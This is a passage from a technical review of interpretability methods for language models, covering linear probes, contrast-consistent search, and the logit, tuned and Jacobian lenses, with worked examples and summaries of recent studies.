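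On average, only 17% of Llama's hidden states were recovering, so failed states were discarded until the classes were equal in size, but only from the training set. The mean AUROC across tasks was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, though Qwen's probe reached only 0.52 on the causal judgement task. Interpreting these scores requires control experiments, because a hidden state's position in the text also helps predict its label.

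### Mean difference and discriminant direction

A probe's direction can also come straight from averages, with no search. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean hidden states of the two classes, the difference of class means is

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this for the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the entries vary together within a class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

With classes of equal size, both methods place the cut-off halfway between the means, so b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2.

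Suppose that hidden states have two entries and that both classes follow normal distributions with covariance [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and means that differ by (1, 0). The classes don't differ on the second entry, so the mean-difference direction, (1, 0), gives that entry zero weight. Along this direction, the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1. A cut-off halfway between the means is therefore half a standard deviation from each, and the accuracy is about 69%.

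For LDA, Σ⁻¹(1, 0) is proportional to (1, −0.8). The means are still 1 apart along this direction, but the variance is now 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.64 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. Each mean is 0.83 standard deviations from the cut-off, and accuracy rises to about 80%. The second entry shares much of the first entry's noise, so subtracting 0.8 times the second entry reduces the noise without changing the signal.

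LDA is the best possible classifier under these assumptions, but it needs a good estimate of Σ. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimate has no inverse, so the builder has to simplify or regularise it. The mean difference needs no tuning and works better with little data. Logistic regression approaches the LDA direction when data are plentiful and the assumptions hold, and approaches the difference of means of the standardised data when the penalty is very strong.

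No single method detects every concept best. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations better than the mean difference did, but the mean difference was better for sycophancy. A direction that detects a concept well is also not necessarily good for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the best direction for detection with the best direction for steering in six combinations of model and concept, and the two differed in all six.

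### Weights and patterns

In the worked example, the second entry gets a weight of −0.8 even though it carries no information about the class on its own. The concept does not lower the second entry, despite the negative weight, so the weights can't be read as a description of the concept.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that a linear classifier trained on brain recordings can give a large weight to a sensor that picks up no brain signal. Suppose that one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both sensors get equally large weights. A surgeon who used the weights to locate a brain function could operate in the wrong place.

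They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. A probe's weight vector is a filter. For a single probe, the corresponding pattern is, up to scale,

a = Cov(h) w

where Cov(h) is the covariance of the hidden states. In the worked example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by the shared covariance gives (0.36, 0), which points along the true difference between the classes. Including the variation between classes changes the length of the result but not its direction.

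In language models, a probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared them for 150 probes and found a median cosine similarity of 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The pattern was almost identical to the difference of class means, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The weights also varied more between the five versions of each probe, which were trained on overlapping sets of questions. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for patterns. So the largest weights are a poor guide to where a model stores a concept, and two probes with different weights may be detecting the same thing.

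A pattern doesn't isolate the concept either, because it contains everything that differs on average between the two classes. If the positive examples are longer, the pattern includes the effect of length. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows in simulations that patterns recover the true concept direction where classifier weights diverge from it, but the concept is the only systematic difference between the simulated classes.

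### Probes trained without labels

What a model knows is hard to label, especially if it might know things that its labellers don't. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces labels with a logical constraint. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1.

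CCS turns each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It subtracts the mean hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then fits a linear probe with outputs p₊ and p₋ by minimising the average over all questions of

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term rewards consistency. The second rewards confidence, because without it a probe that always output 0.5 would have a loss of zero. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss does not determine which end of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both options and used labels to pick the more accurate one.

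CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Prompts that began with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

The main objection is that properties other than truth also satisfy the rule. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that any yes-no property of the questions does. For example, if h is 1 for questions that mention a spider and 0 for the rest, a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has zero loss. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear map can express them.

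To address that gap, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, CCS probes did no better than chance at telling positive from negative reviews, and many separated the two added words with 100% accuracy. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Principal component analysis, which just finds the direction of greatest variation, gave similar results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the loss favours whichever feature changes most between the two texts of a pair, because a feature that barely changes cannot produce confident, opposite outputs.

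These prompts were artificial, and the effect was as clear in an instruction-tuned model only when Alice was made much more insistent. But the effect is a serious problem for the intended use of CCS, because a model could have a prominent feature for what people believe as well as one for what is true, and CCS cannot distinguish them.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, published at the AAAI conference, add a test of whether a CCS probe treats opposite statements as opposites. They pair a safe statement with a harmful one, add "Yes" and "No" to each, and get four scores: s₊ and s₋ for the safe statement, t₊ and t₋ for the harmful one. Their contradiction index is

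CI = s₊t₊ + s₋t₋

which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar consistency measures whether accepting one matches rejecting the other:

PC = ½[(s₊ − t₋)² + (s₋ − t₊)²] · sign(s₊ − t₊) · sign(t₋ − s₋)

Small positive values are good, and a negative value means the preference flips between "Yes" and "No". With s₊ = 0.92, s₋ = 0.08, t₊ = 0.11 and t₋ = 0.89, CI is 0.17 and PC is 0.001. Neither number is enough alone, since a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a PC of zero. Even together, they don't determine which side the probe favours. In another example from the paper, the probe prefers the harmful statement, but CI and PC are almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.003.

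Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models on pairs of statements that differed by the word "not", and on copies of those pairs with "not" replaced by the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, the replacement changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average, while switching from negated to rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes were therefore responding to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word. However, the comparison covered only layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, so choosing the layers required labels. Negating a harmful stereotype also changes whether it is true, whether it is offensive and whether most people would agree with it, so a probe that passes this test could be tracking any of the three.

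## Fitting a lens to the model's own predictions

The logit lens needs no training, but its top tokens are often nonsense in early layers. In 2023, researchers at EleutherAI and FAR (an AI safety organisation) introduced the tuned lens, which fits a correction for each layer to the model's own final predictions.

### The logit lens

In a model with L layers, the final hidden state is the state after layer k plus everything that the later layers add:

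h(L) = h(k) + (additions of layers k+1 to L)

The model's prediction is softmax(W_U · norm(h(L))), where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is a rescaling step that brings the hidden state to a standard size. Setting the later additions to zero leaves h(L) = h(k), which gives the logit lens:

LogitLens(h(k)) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(k)))

The logit lens at layer k gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer did nothing. Some evidence supports this assumption. The tuned lens's developers deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, an EleutherAI model, on its own, and only deleting the first layer made the model's predictions much worse. They also found that what each layer adds to the hidden state nearly always points slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error, so an intermediate hidden state is something like a draft of the final one. But the logit lens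 deletes all the later layers at once, which is a much bigger change than deleting one.

The developers found that the logit lens has a systematic bias. They averaged its probabilities over many positions, did the same for the final layer, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens, on average, a sixteenth of the probability that the final layer gives them, and 5 bits means a thirty-second. (This average is a geometric mean, weighted by the final layer's probabilities.) With a bias this large, a shift in the readout between two layers is poor evidence that the model's prediction has changed, because part of the shift occurs on every text.

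In BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, the logit lens gave a very high probability to the token the model had just read, at many layers and positions. Much of this is probably due to weight tying, which means using the same matrix to look up each token's starting vector and to score tokens at the end, as many models do. Before the first layer runs, the input token's score is then its vector's dot product with itself, apart from rescaling, and this is usually higher than its dot product with any other token's vector. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 and OPT, which both tie their weights, the readout before the first layer gives the actual next word a surprisal of tens of nats. Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so 20 nats is a probability of about two in a billion.

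The logit lens also assumes that all layers store information in the same way. EleutherAI checked this in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their covariances were, and the final layer's often differed sharply from those of earlier layers. According to the documentation for EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software library, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers.

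For example, suppose that hidden states have two entries, the vocabulary is "cat" and "dog", and the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". If an early layer represents an upcoming "cat" as (0, 2), the logit lens (ignoring rescaling) gives "dog" a probability of 0.88, because it uses the second entry as the logit for "dog".

### The tuned lens and its training

The tuned lens corrects the hidden state before applying the unembedding:

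TunedLens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Ah + b))

Each layer has its own A and b. The square matrix A can rotate and stretch the hidden state, and the offset b shifts it by the same amount on every text. In the example above, a matrix that swaps the two entries would turn (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the lens would give "cat" a probability of 0.88. Some papers write the corrected state as h + Ah + b, which describes the same lens, but A is then the difference between the full matrix and the identity matrix.

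Training minimises the KL divergence of the lens's prediction from the model's final prediction, averaged over the positions in a corpus:

loss = average of KL(final prediction ‖ lens prediction)

In the 2023 recipe, A starts as the identity matrix and b as zero, so the tuned lens is initially the same as the logit lens. A weight decay of 0.001 pulls it back towards that starting point during training. The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The learning rate falls linearly from 1.0 over 250 steps, and the developers capped the length of the gradient at 1. Each step uses 2^18 (262,144) tokens, or about 66 million over the whole run. Where possible, the text came from validation data for the model's original training, with a separate slice for testing. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a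 machine with eight A40 GPUs.

Reusing the model's unembedding keeps the lens fairly small. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state and GPT-2's vocabulary, the matrix A has about 17 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix for the layer would have about 206 million. The developers also tried training new unembeddings, but these needed considerably more training steps and larger batches, and their predictions were often worse.

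The lens could instead learn to predict the token that actually comes next in the text, but this would reward it for using any predictive regularity in the hidden state, including those the model never uses. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that spiders have six legs. Training on the actual text would reward the lens for predicting "eight", whereas training on the model's output rewards it for predicting "six". A lens that matches the output perfectly has a loss of zero, so it can't reduce its loss further by predicting the text better than the model does. Training on the output doesn't restrict how the lens reaches its prediction, however, so A and b can still perform computations that the model leaves to later layers, as long as the result resembles the output.

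The developers measured accuracy by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal of the true next token. A perplexity of 20 is as good as guessing evenly among 20 tokens. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens at intermediate layers. It also allowed experiments on BLOOM and GPT-Neo that the logit lens's errors had ruled out. In an ablation test, directions that were important to the tuned lens's predictions tended to be important to the model's output as well.

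A lens fitted to one layer often works on its neighbours. The transfer penalty is the rise in average surprisal when a lens trained on one layer is used on another. In Pythia 12B, this penalty was low between nearby layers and tended to be lower between layers whose hidden states had similar covariance (a rank correlation of −0.78). The penalty also depended on the direction of transfer. From about the fifth layer on, two entries of the hidden state vary far more than the rest, and lenses trained on layers with these outliers did worse on layers without them than the other way round. Lenses also transferred well from a base model to its fine-tuned versions.

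### Undertrained lenses

Many studies have used the fitted lenses that the developers published instead of training new ones. According to Riccio and Maturo, a November 2025 revision of the tuned lens paper describes these lenses as severely undertrained and reports that training with Muon, a newer optimiser, brings the lens's predictions much closer to the model's output. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to how well an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) can match the output.

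Muon orthogonalises each update to a weight matrix, which spreads the update over many directions instead of a few. This may help because of the outlier entries in the hidden states. The gradient for A is a sum of products between an error vector and a hidden state, so if two entries of the hidden state are far larger than the others, most of each ordinary update goes to the two columns of A that multiply them. Muon doesn't seem to need more hardware. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of sycophancy, used Muon to train lenses on the same kind of eight-GPU machine.

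Because of undertraining, the older findings probably understate the learned lens's advantage over the logit lens, since a lens that starts as the logit lens and stops training early has not improved as much as it could. They might also overstate how well lenses transfer between layers. Two lenses that have both stayed close to the identity matrix are similar, so they can replace each other more easily than two fully trained ones can.

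Later studies that rely on the released lenses have the same problem. Riccio and Maturo used them to measure how late in the network a model's prediction of a word settles. They computed the word's surprisal at every layer, then averaged the depths at which it changed, weighting each depth by the size of the change. For example, if surprisal starts at 10 and is 9, 5, 4 and 4 after four successive layers, the changes are 1, 4, 1 and 0. Their midpoints are at depths 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the weighted average depth is 0.375.

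Across ten models and eight collections of English reading times, people spent longer reading words for which the models' predictions settled late than equally surprising words for which they settled early. The effect was small and depended on the lens. Adding a measure of how late the predictions settled improved the prediction of held-out reading times by 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word with the tuned lens. With the logit lens, excluding the readout before the first layer, the improvement was 0.01 thousandths, indistinguishable from zero. Riccio and Maturo leave open how large the effect would be with better-trained lenses.

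### What matching the output rewards

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so its objective penalises it for showing intermediate steps, and better training only brings it closer to that objective. Suppose that a middle layer represents "spider" on the way to the answer "eight", and consider only these two tokens. The model's final prediction is 95% "eight" and 5% "spider". A lens that puts 95% on "spider", accurately showing the intermediate step, has a loss of 0.95·ln(19) + 0.05·ln(1/19) ≈ 2.65. A lens that gives each token 50% has a loss of 0.49, less than a fifth as much. The loss is lowest when the lens skips the intermediate step and matches the final 95% on "eight".

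A linear map can often make that jump. If "spider" and a question about legs often appear together before "eight" in the training text, A can learn to turn the directions for "spider" and for counting legs into evidence for "eight". The lens then gives the right output before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the objective correlational rather than causal for this reason. In its comparison, the tuned lens predicted the model's output better than the logit lens and the Jacobian lens at every depth, but was the worst of the three at recovering intermediate concepts. KL divergence from the output therefore measures how well a lens anticipates the output, and should not be used to choose a lens for finding unspoken steps.

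The same problem may explain why the tuned lens does badly on images. Some language models take in an image as a series of vectors called visual tokens, each representing a patch of the image. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses for four combinations of language model and image encoder, following the 2023 recipe closely but with a learning rate of 0.1. Compared with the logit lens, the share of visual tokens with an interpretable readout rose by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and fell in the other three. The model's next-token prediction at an image patch probably has little to do with what the patch shows, so training a lens to match that prediction helps little. The lenses may also have been undertrained.

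Anticipating the model's output is the right objective for studying how a prediction develops. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an inserted instruction to print a wrong answer. The tuned lens gave the probability of each answer at every layer, and a detector fitted on normal prompts flagged unusual trajectories. On five of the tasks, the detector's AUROC rounded to 1.00, compared with 0.61 to 1.00 when it used the logit lens. But a lens wasn't necessary for this, since a simple distance measure on the hidden states of one middle layer also scored 1.00 on all five. The tuned lens clearly beat that measure on only one of the nine tasks.

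The tuned lens is better supported as a way to estimate how difficult an example is. Its developers counted how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer stopped changing, and compared this with how late in training the model settled on its answer. With the tuned lens, the two measures were positively correlated on all eleven reported tasks. The correlation was higher than the logit lens's on eight tasks, and the logit lens's correlation was negative on two.

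### The offset in early layers

In the early layers, even the tuned lens's success at predicting the output can be misleading. The Anthropic team compared tuned and logit lenses over roughly the first third of the network. The two lenses' vectors for the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but their readouts were very different. When the team removed the offset b from the tuned lens, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell to almost zero. The matrix A therefore had little effect in these layers, and the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input.

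The training objective explains how a constant can be worth so much. Suppose that a lens could extract nothing from the hidden state and had to give the same distribution q at every position. If p̄ is the average of the model's final predictions, the loss is

loss = constant − Σ p̄(token) · log q(token)

where the constant doesn't depend on q. The minimum is at q = p̄, so the best fixed readout is the model's average prediction, which for English text is topped by common tokens such as "the" and the comma. This readout has no bias at all by the developers' measure, since that measure compares averages. Low bias is therefore necessary for a good lens, but a lens can achieve it without reading anything.

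The offset finding is relevant to a disagreement about what early layers do. Common tokens dominate the tuned lens's early readouts, which could mean that the model begins with a crude guess based on word frequency and refines it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested whether these tokens were an artefact of the lens. Common tokens had comparable probability in the lens's readouts and in the model's final predictions. The researchers also trained lenses in which the most frequent token contributed to updates a thousand times less often, and it still dominated the early readouts. They concluded that the common tokens reflect the information in the early layers.

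The first test is inconclusive because a lens that always returned p̄ would pass it. The second is stronger, but the training target is a full distribution, so "the" may still receive probability at positions where another token comes next. The conclusion is plausible in a limited sense, because if an affine map could easily extract something more specific from these layers, training would reward it for doing so. But this doesn't show that the model is guessing "the". In the Anthropic team's comparison, the early readouts differed from the logit lens's because of a vector in the lens that the model never computes.

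The offset may also make meaningless vectors look meaningful. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports a test that passed directions from the weights of a small Pythia model through the logit lens and the tuned lens, then scored how similar in meaning the top tokens were to each other. For one set of attention weights, real directions scored 0.116 with the logit lens and 0.167 with the tuned lens. Directions from randomly shuffled weights scored 0.070 and 0.116, so they looked as coherent through the tuned lens as real directions did through the logit lens. An offset that pushes every readout towards the same group of tokens would make random directions look more coherent, but the paper does not test that explanation.

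How much a lens can recover from early layers also depends on the model. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that the tuned lens's early readouts were further from the final prediction in models with tied weights. They were further in GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) than in Pythia-2.8B (untied), and in Qwen3-4B (tied) than in Qwen3-8B (untied). These pairs differ in other ways too, but a comparison of tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B gave the same result. A poor early readout may therefore reflect how a model's input and output vectors are related more than how much its early layers have computed.

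It is unclear whether the offset would matter as much in a better-trained lens. The 2023 recipe starts A at the identity matrix and pulls it back toward the identity during training, so an undertrained lens could have an A close to the identity even if the layer held information that a different A could extract. If the Anthropic team's lens was trained in a similar way, longer training or Muon might change the result. Researchers can check a particular lens by removing b, or by reading hidden states from unrelated texts, and seeing which tokens stay at the top. Tokens that disappear without b, or that appear regardless of the text, are not evidence about what the model has computed.

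## Fitting a lens from the model's Jacobian

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which rewards it for skipping intermediate steps. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which has no such objective, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They measured how small changes to a hidden state affect the final hidden states that follow, and averaged the results into one matrix per layer. The Jacobian lens also lacks the offset that gave the tuned lens nearly all of its advantage in early layers.

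### From a small change to a lens

Suppose someone adds a tiny amount to one entry of the middle-layer hidden state at "webs" in the prompt about the animal that spins webs. The final hidden states at "webs" and at every later position change slightly. Earlier positions stay the same because information only flows forward through the text. Dividing the change in a final-layer entry by the amount added gives a rate. For each pair of positions, the Jacobian matrix is the table of these rates for every pairing of a middle-layer entry with a final-layer entry. It is the same size as the tuned lens's matrix A.

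The lens uses the average of these matrices. If h(k)ₜ is the hidden state at layer k and position t, and L is the last layer, then

J(k) = average of ∂h(L)ₜ′ / ∂h(k)ₜ over texts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

The standard version averages over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, from a source that resembles the model's original training data. To read a hidden state, the user multiplies it by J(k) and applies the model's own rescaling and unembedding:

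JacobianLens(h(k)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(k) h(k)))

Each row of W_U J(k) is the lens's direction for one token. Replacing J(k) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Averaging over texts is meant to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from its use of that word in one text. Suppose that pushing a hidden state in the "spider" direction always raises the score of "spider" by 1 and the score of one other word by 2. The other word is "eight" in a text about legs, "web" in a text about homes, and "venom" in a text about bites. A lens fitted to any one of these texts would rank the other word first. Over 100 texts that each favour a different word, the average effect is still 1 for "spider" but only 0.02 for each of the others. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call averaging "the conceptual heart of the method" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations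 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A regression from middle-layer states to final states would also give one matrix per layer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why this matrix should differ from the Jacobian. If a middle-layer state represents basketball, the regression estimates what the final state will represent, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian describes how the final state would change if basketball were represented very slightly more strongly. Such a small change is unlikely to set off further nonlinear processing, so the Jacobian's readout stays closer to what the hidden state already contains.

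### The recipe and its cost

The fitting procedure needs no labels and no optimiser. In outline:

```
for each text:
    run the model and store h[k][t] for all layers k, positions t
    for i = 1 to d:                  # d = numbers per hidden state
        s = entry i of the target-layer state, summed over positions
        for each layer k:
            G = gradient of s with respect to h[k]
            row i of J_text[k] = mean of G over positions
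J[k] = mean of J_text[k] over texts
```

Each pass through the inner loop backpropagates one gradient, which gives row i for every layer at once. The code sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If all texts have 128 tokens and every pair of positions counts equally, the only difference is that J(k) is 64.5 times as large, and the rescaling step removes this factor. Weighting every pair equally makes the average mostly reflect changes at early tokens, because a change at the first position counts in 128 pairs and a change at the last position counts in only one.

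The Anthropic team tested most of these choices on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and few of them mattered much:

| Choice | Default | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Second-to-last | Last | The last layer sometimes adds noisy tokens |
| Attention pattern | Free to change | Held fixed | Holding it fixed can strengthen the effect of ablations |
| Averaging | Mean | Median | The mean is slightly better at finding intermediate steps |
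| Number of texts | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | Ten texts already beat the logit and tuned lenses |
| Positions used | All | Leave out the first few, or those before punctuation | No meaningful improvement |

The benefit of including later positions is less clear. Nanda interprets the Anthropic results as showing that a lens restricted to t′ = t only mildly outperforms the logit lens, so that most of the advantage comes from later tokens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) fitted several versions of the lens to Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, on the same 200 texts and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The full lens averaged 18.7, a lens with only t′ = t averaged 17.1, and a lens without those pairs averaged 15.0. In that model, a lens using only the current position achieved most of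 the full lens's performance.

They also found that a small share of position pairs had much larger derivatives than the rest. Keeping only the largest 20% of pairs raised the average count to 22.1, but keeping only 1% reduced it to 16.5. The filter did not help on two-step questions, where the count went from 16.6 to 16.4. A lens gets a higher count by showing a concept in many places, including places where the model may not be using it. Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress.

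Fitting a lens takes one backward pass per text for each entry in the hidden state. With 4,096 entries, 1,000 texts take about 4.1 million backward passes, which run in batches, and ten texts take about 41,000. Nanda's review reports fitting a lens to the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on four texts in about an hour, using eight H200 processors. At that rate of two processor-hours per text, 1,000 texts would take 2,000 processor-hours. For *U-Space*, a study of uncertainty in language models, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) fitted a lens to Magistral 1.1 on 100 Wikipedia texts, about the number suggested in Anthropic's published code.

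Many users don't need to fit a lens themselves. Neuronpedia hosts lenses for open models, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers lenses for eight models, each with a matched R-Lens, a newer variant.

### Known intermediate steps and next tokens

To compare lenses, the Anthropic team assembled six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step: two-step questions, questions in languages other than English, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets, passages that evoke a concept without naming it, and misspelled words. Each intermediate step was a single token that did not appear in the prompt and was not the model's next word. The team chose one position per prompt and counted the step as recovered at k if the lens ranked it among the top k tokens there at any layer. The final score combined the results for many values of k, and a score of 1 meant that the lens always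 ranked the step first.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and evocative passages, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing from the couplets and the evocative passages because it anticipates the next token, which was a line break or a full stop at the positions tested there.

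In one two-step question, the prompt described a planet without naming it and asked for its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the network's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onward.

The ranking nearly reversed when the team measured how closely each lens matched the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens matched it best, and the Jacobian lens had a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Anyone looking for intermediate steps therefore has to compare lenses on prompts with known steps, not by KL divergence.

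The recovery score favors lenses whose top tokens vary across layers, because a hit at any layer counts. A lens with a different top ten at each of 25 layers gets 250 guesses, while one that shows the same ten tokens throughout gets ten. This puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage, since it tends to repeat the model's upcoming answer. The score also doesn't measure false positives, because it ignores the wrong words that a lens ranks highly. Changing a hidden state along the Jacobian lens's directions affected the model's answers more than changing it along the other lenses' directions, which is better evidence for the Jacobian lens than its recovery score.

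The choice of measure also explains part of an apparent failure. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This agrees with Anthropic's next-token result, and the post did not test unspoken steps. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is more surprising because it averages over later positions. But both models are tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

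The post is still useful to anyone fitting a lens. Its author checked the code by confirming that an identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and that the computed derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes to within one part in a million. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the average rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, so including those tokens made the lens much worse in GPT-2, although Anthropic could safely keep them in Sonnet 4.5.

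Another test kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J(k). The resulting lens had better next-token scores than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top-ranked tokens across 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. A lens can therefore score well on next-token prediction even if its readout doesn't depend on the text.

Replication went better on a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, where Nanda and two students reproduced several of Anthropic's findings with a lens fitted to 25 texts. They used the second-to-last layer as the target and skipped the first four tokens of each text, because the hidden states there were unusually large.

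### What the average derivative estimates

The Jacobian lens replaces a large nonlinear network with one matrix, and it is not obvious why an average of local slopes should describe hidden states far from where anyone measured them. Yan and colleagues answer with Stein's lemma, a result from statistics. If x follows a normal distribution, then for any reasonably smooth function f,

average of f′(x) = Cov(f(x), x) / Var(x)

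The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares line through the points (x, f(x)). The proof integrates by parts, which moves the derivative from f to the density p. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², p′(x) = −p(x)(x − μ)/σ², so the average slope becomes the average of f(x)(x − μ)/σ², which is the covariance divided by the variance. The version for hidden states is

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

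If hidden states were normally distributed, J(k) would be the best linear map, by squared error, from a hidden state to the average of the final states at its own and later positions.

If f(x) = x³ and x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average slope is the average of 3x², which is 3. The least-squares slope, the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x², is also 3.

Two kinds of error remain. One comes from curvature, because even the best line cannot follow a cubic. In this example the line 3x leaves 40% of the variance of x³ unexplained. The other arises when the distribution isn't normal. If x instead follows a Laplace distribution with a variance of 2, which has heavier tails, the average slope is 6 but the least-squares slope is 12. Large values of x dominate the regression, while the average slope gives them less weight. In general, the gap between the two slopes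 is

least-squares slope − average Jacobian = average of (f(h) − mean of f) r(h)ᵀ

where r(h) is the difference between the gradient of the log density at h and the gradient that a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance would have.

In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller for layers closer to the output. Yan and colleagues conclude that the lens fails in early layers because there is too much curvature and non-normality between those layers and the output. The trend supports this, but their total error is hard to interpret because the two terms it adds, the squared error in the outputs and the squared difference between two slope matrices, have different units. The correct sum would weight the slope difference by the covariance of the hidden states.

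Equating the two slopes has a more basic problem. The lemma treats the final state as a function of one hidden state, but the final state also depends on hidden states at other positions, which are correlated with that one. Suppose the output is h + c, where c comes from another position and happens to equal h in every text. Changing h alone changes the output at a rate of 1, so the average derivative is 1. A regression of the output on h gives a slope of 2, even if h is normally distributed, because the slope also includes the effect of whatever is correlated with h. This is how a fitted map ends up producing "eight" when the hidden state contains "spider".

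Hidden states are also far from normal. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the use of Stein's lemma for this reason, citing the few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Their own theory asks which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they write the length of its averaged effect as a product:

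‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_lag(v) · ρ_context(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of v's effect on a later final state. The lag coherence ρ_lag is the fraction of that size that remains after averaging the effects over later positions in the same text, and the context coherence ρ_context is the fraction that then remains after averaging over texts. If v has effects (1, 0) in one text and (0, 1) in another, their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the context coherence is 0.71. If the two effects are equal and opposite, the context coherence is zero.

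The product is true by definition, so Ostrow and colleagues tested whether it predicts what a lens finds when the right answer is known. They generated sequences of tokens from three hidden variables, each moving around a ring, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next token. The models did as well as the best possible predictor, a Bayes filter, for which the researchers could calculate the three factors exactly.

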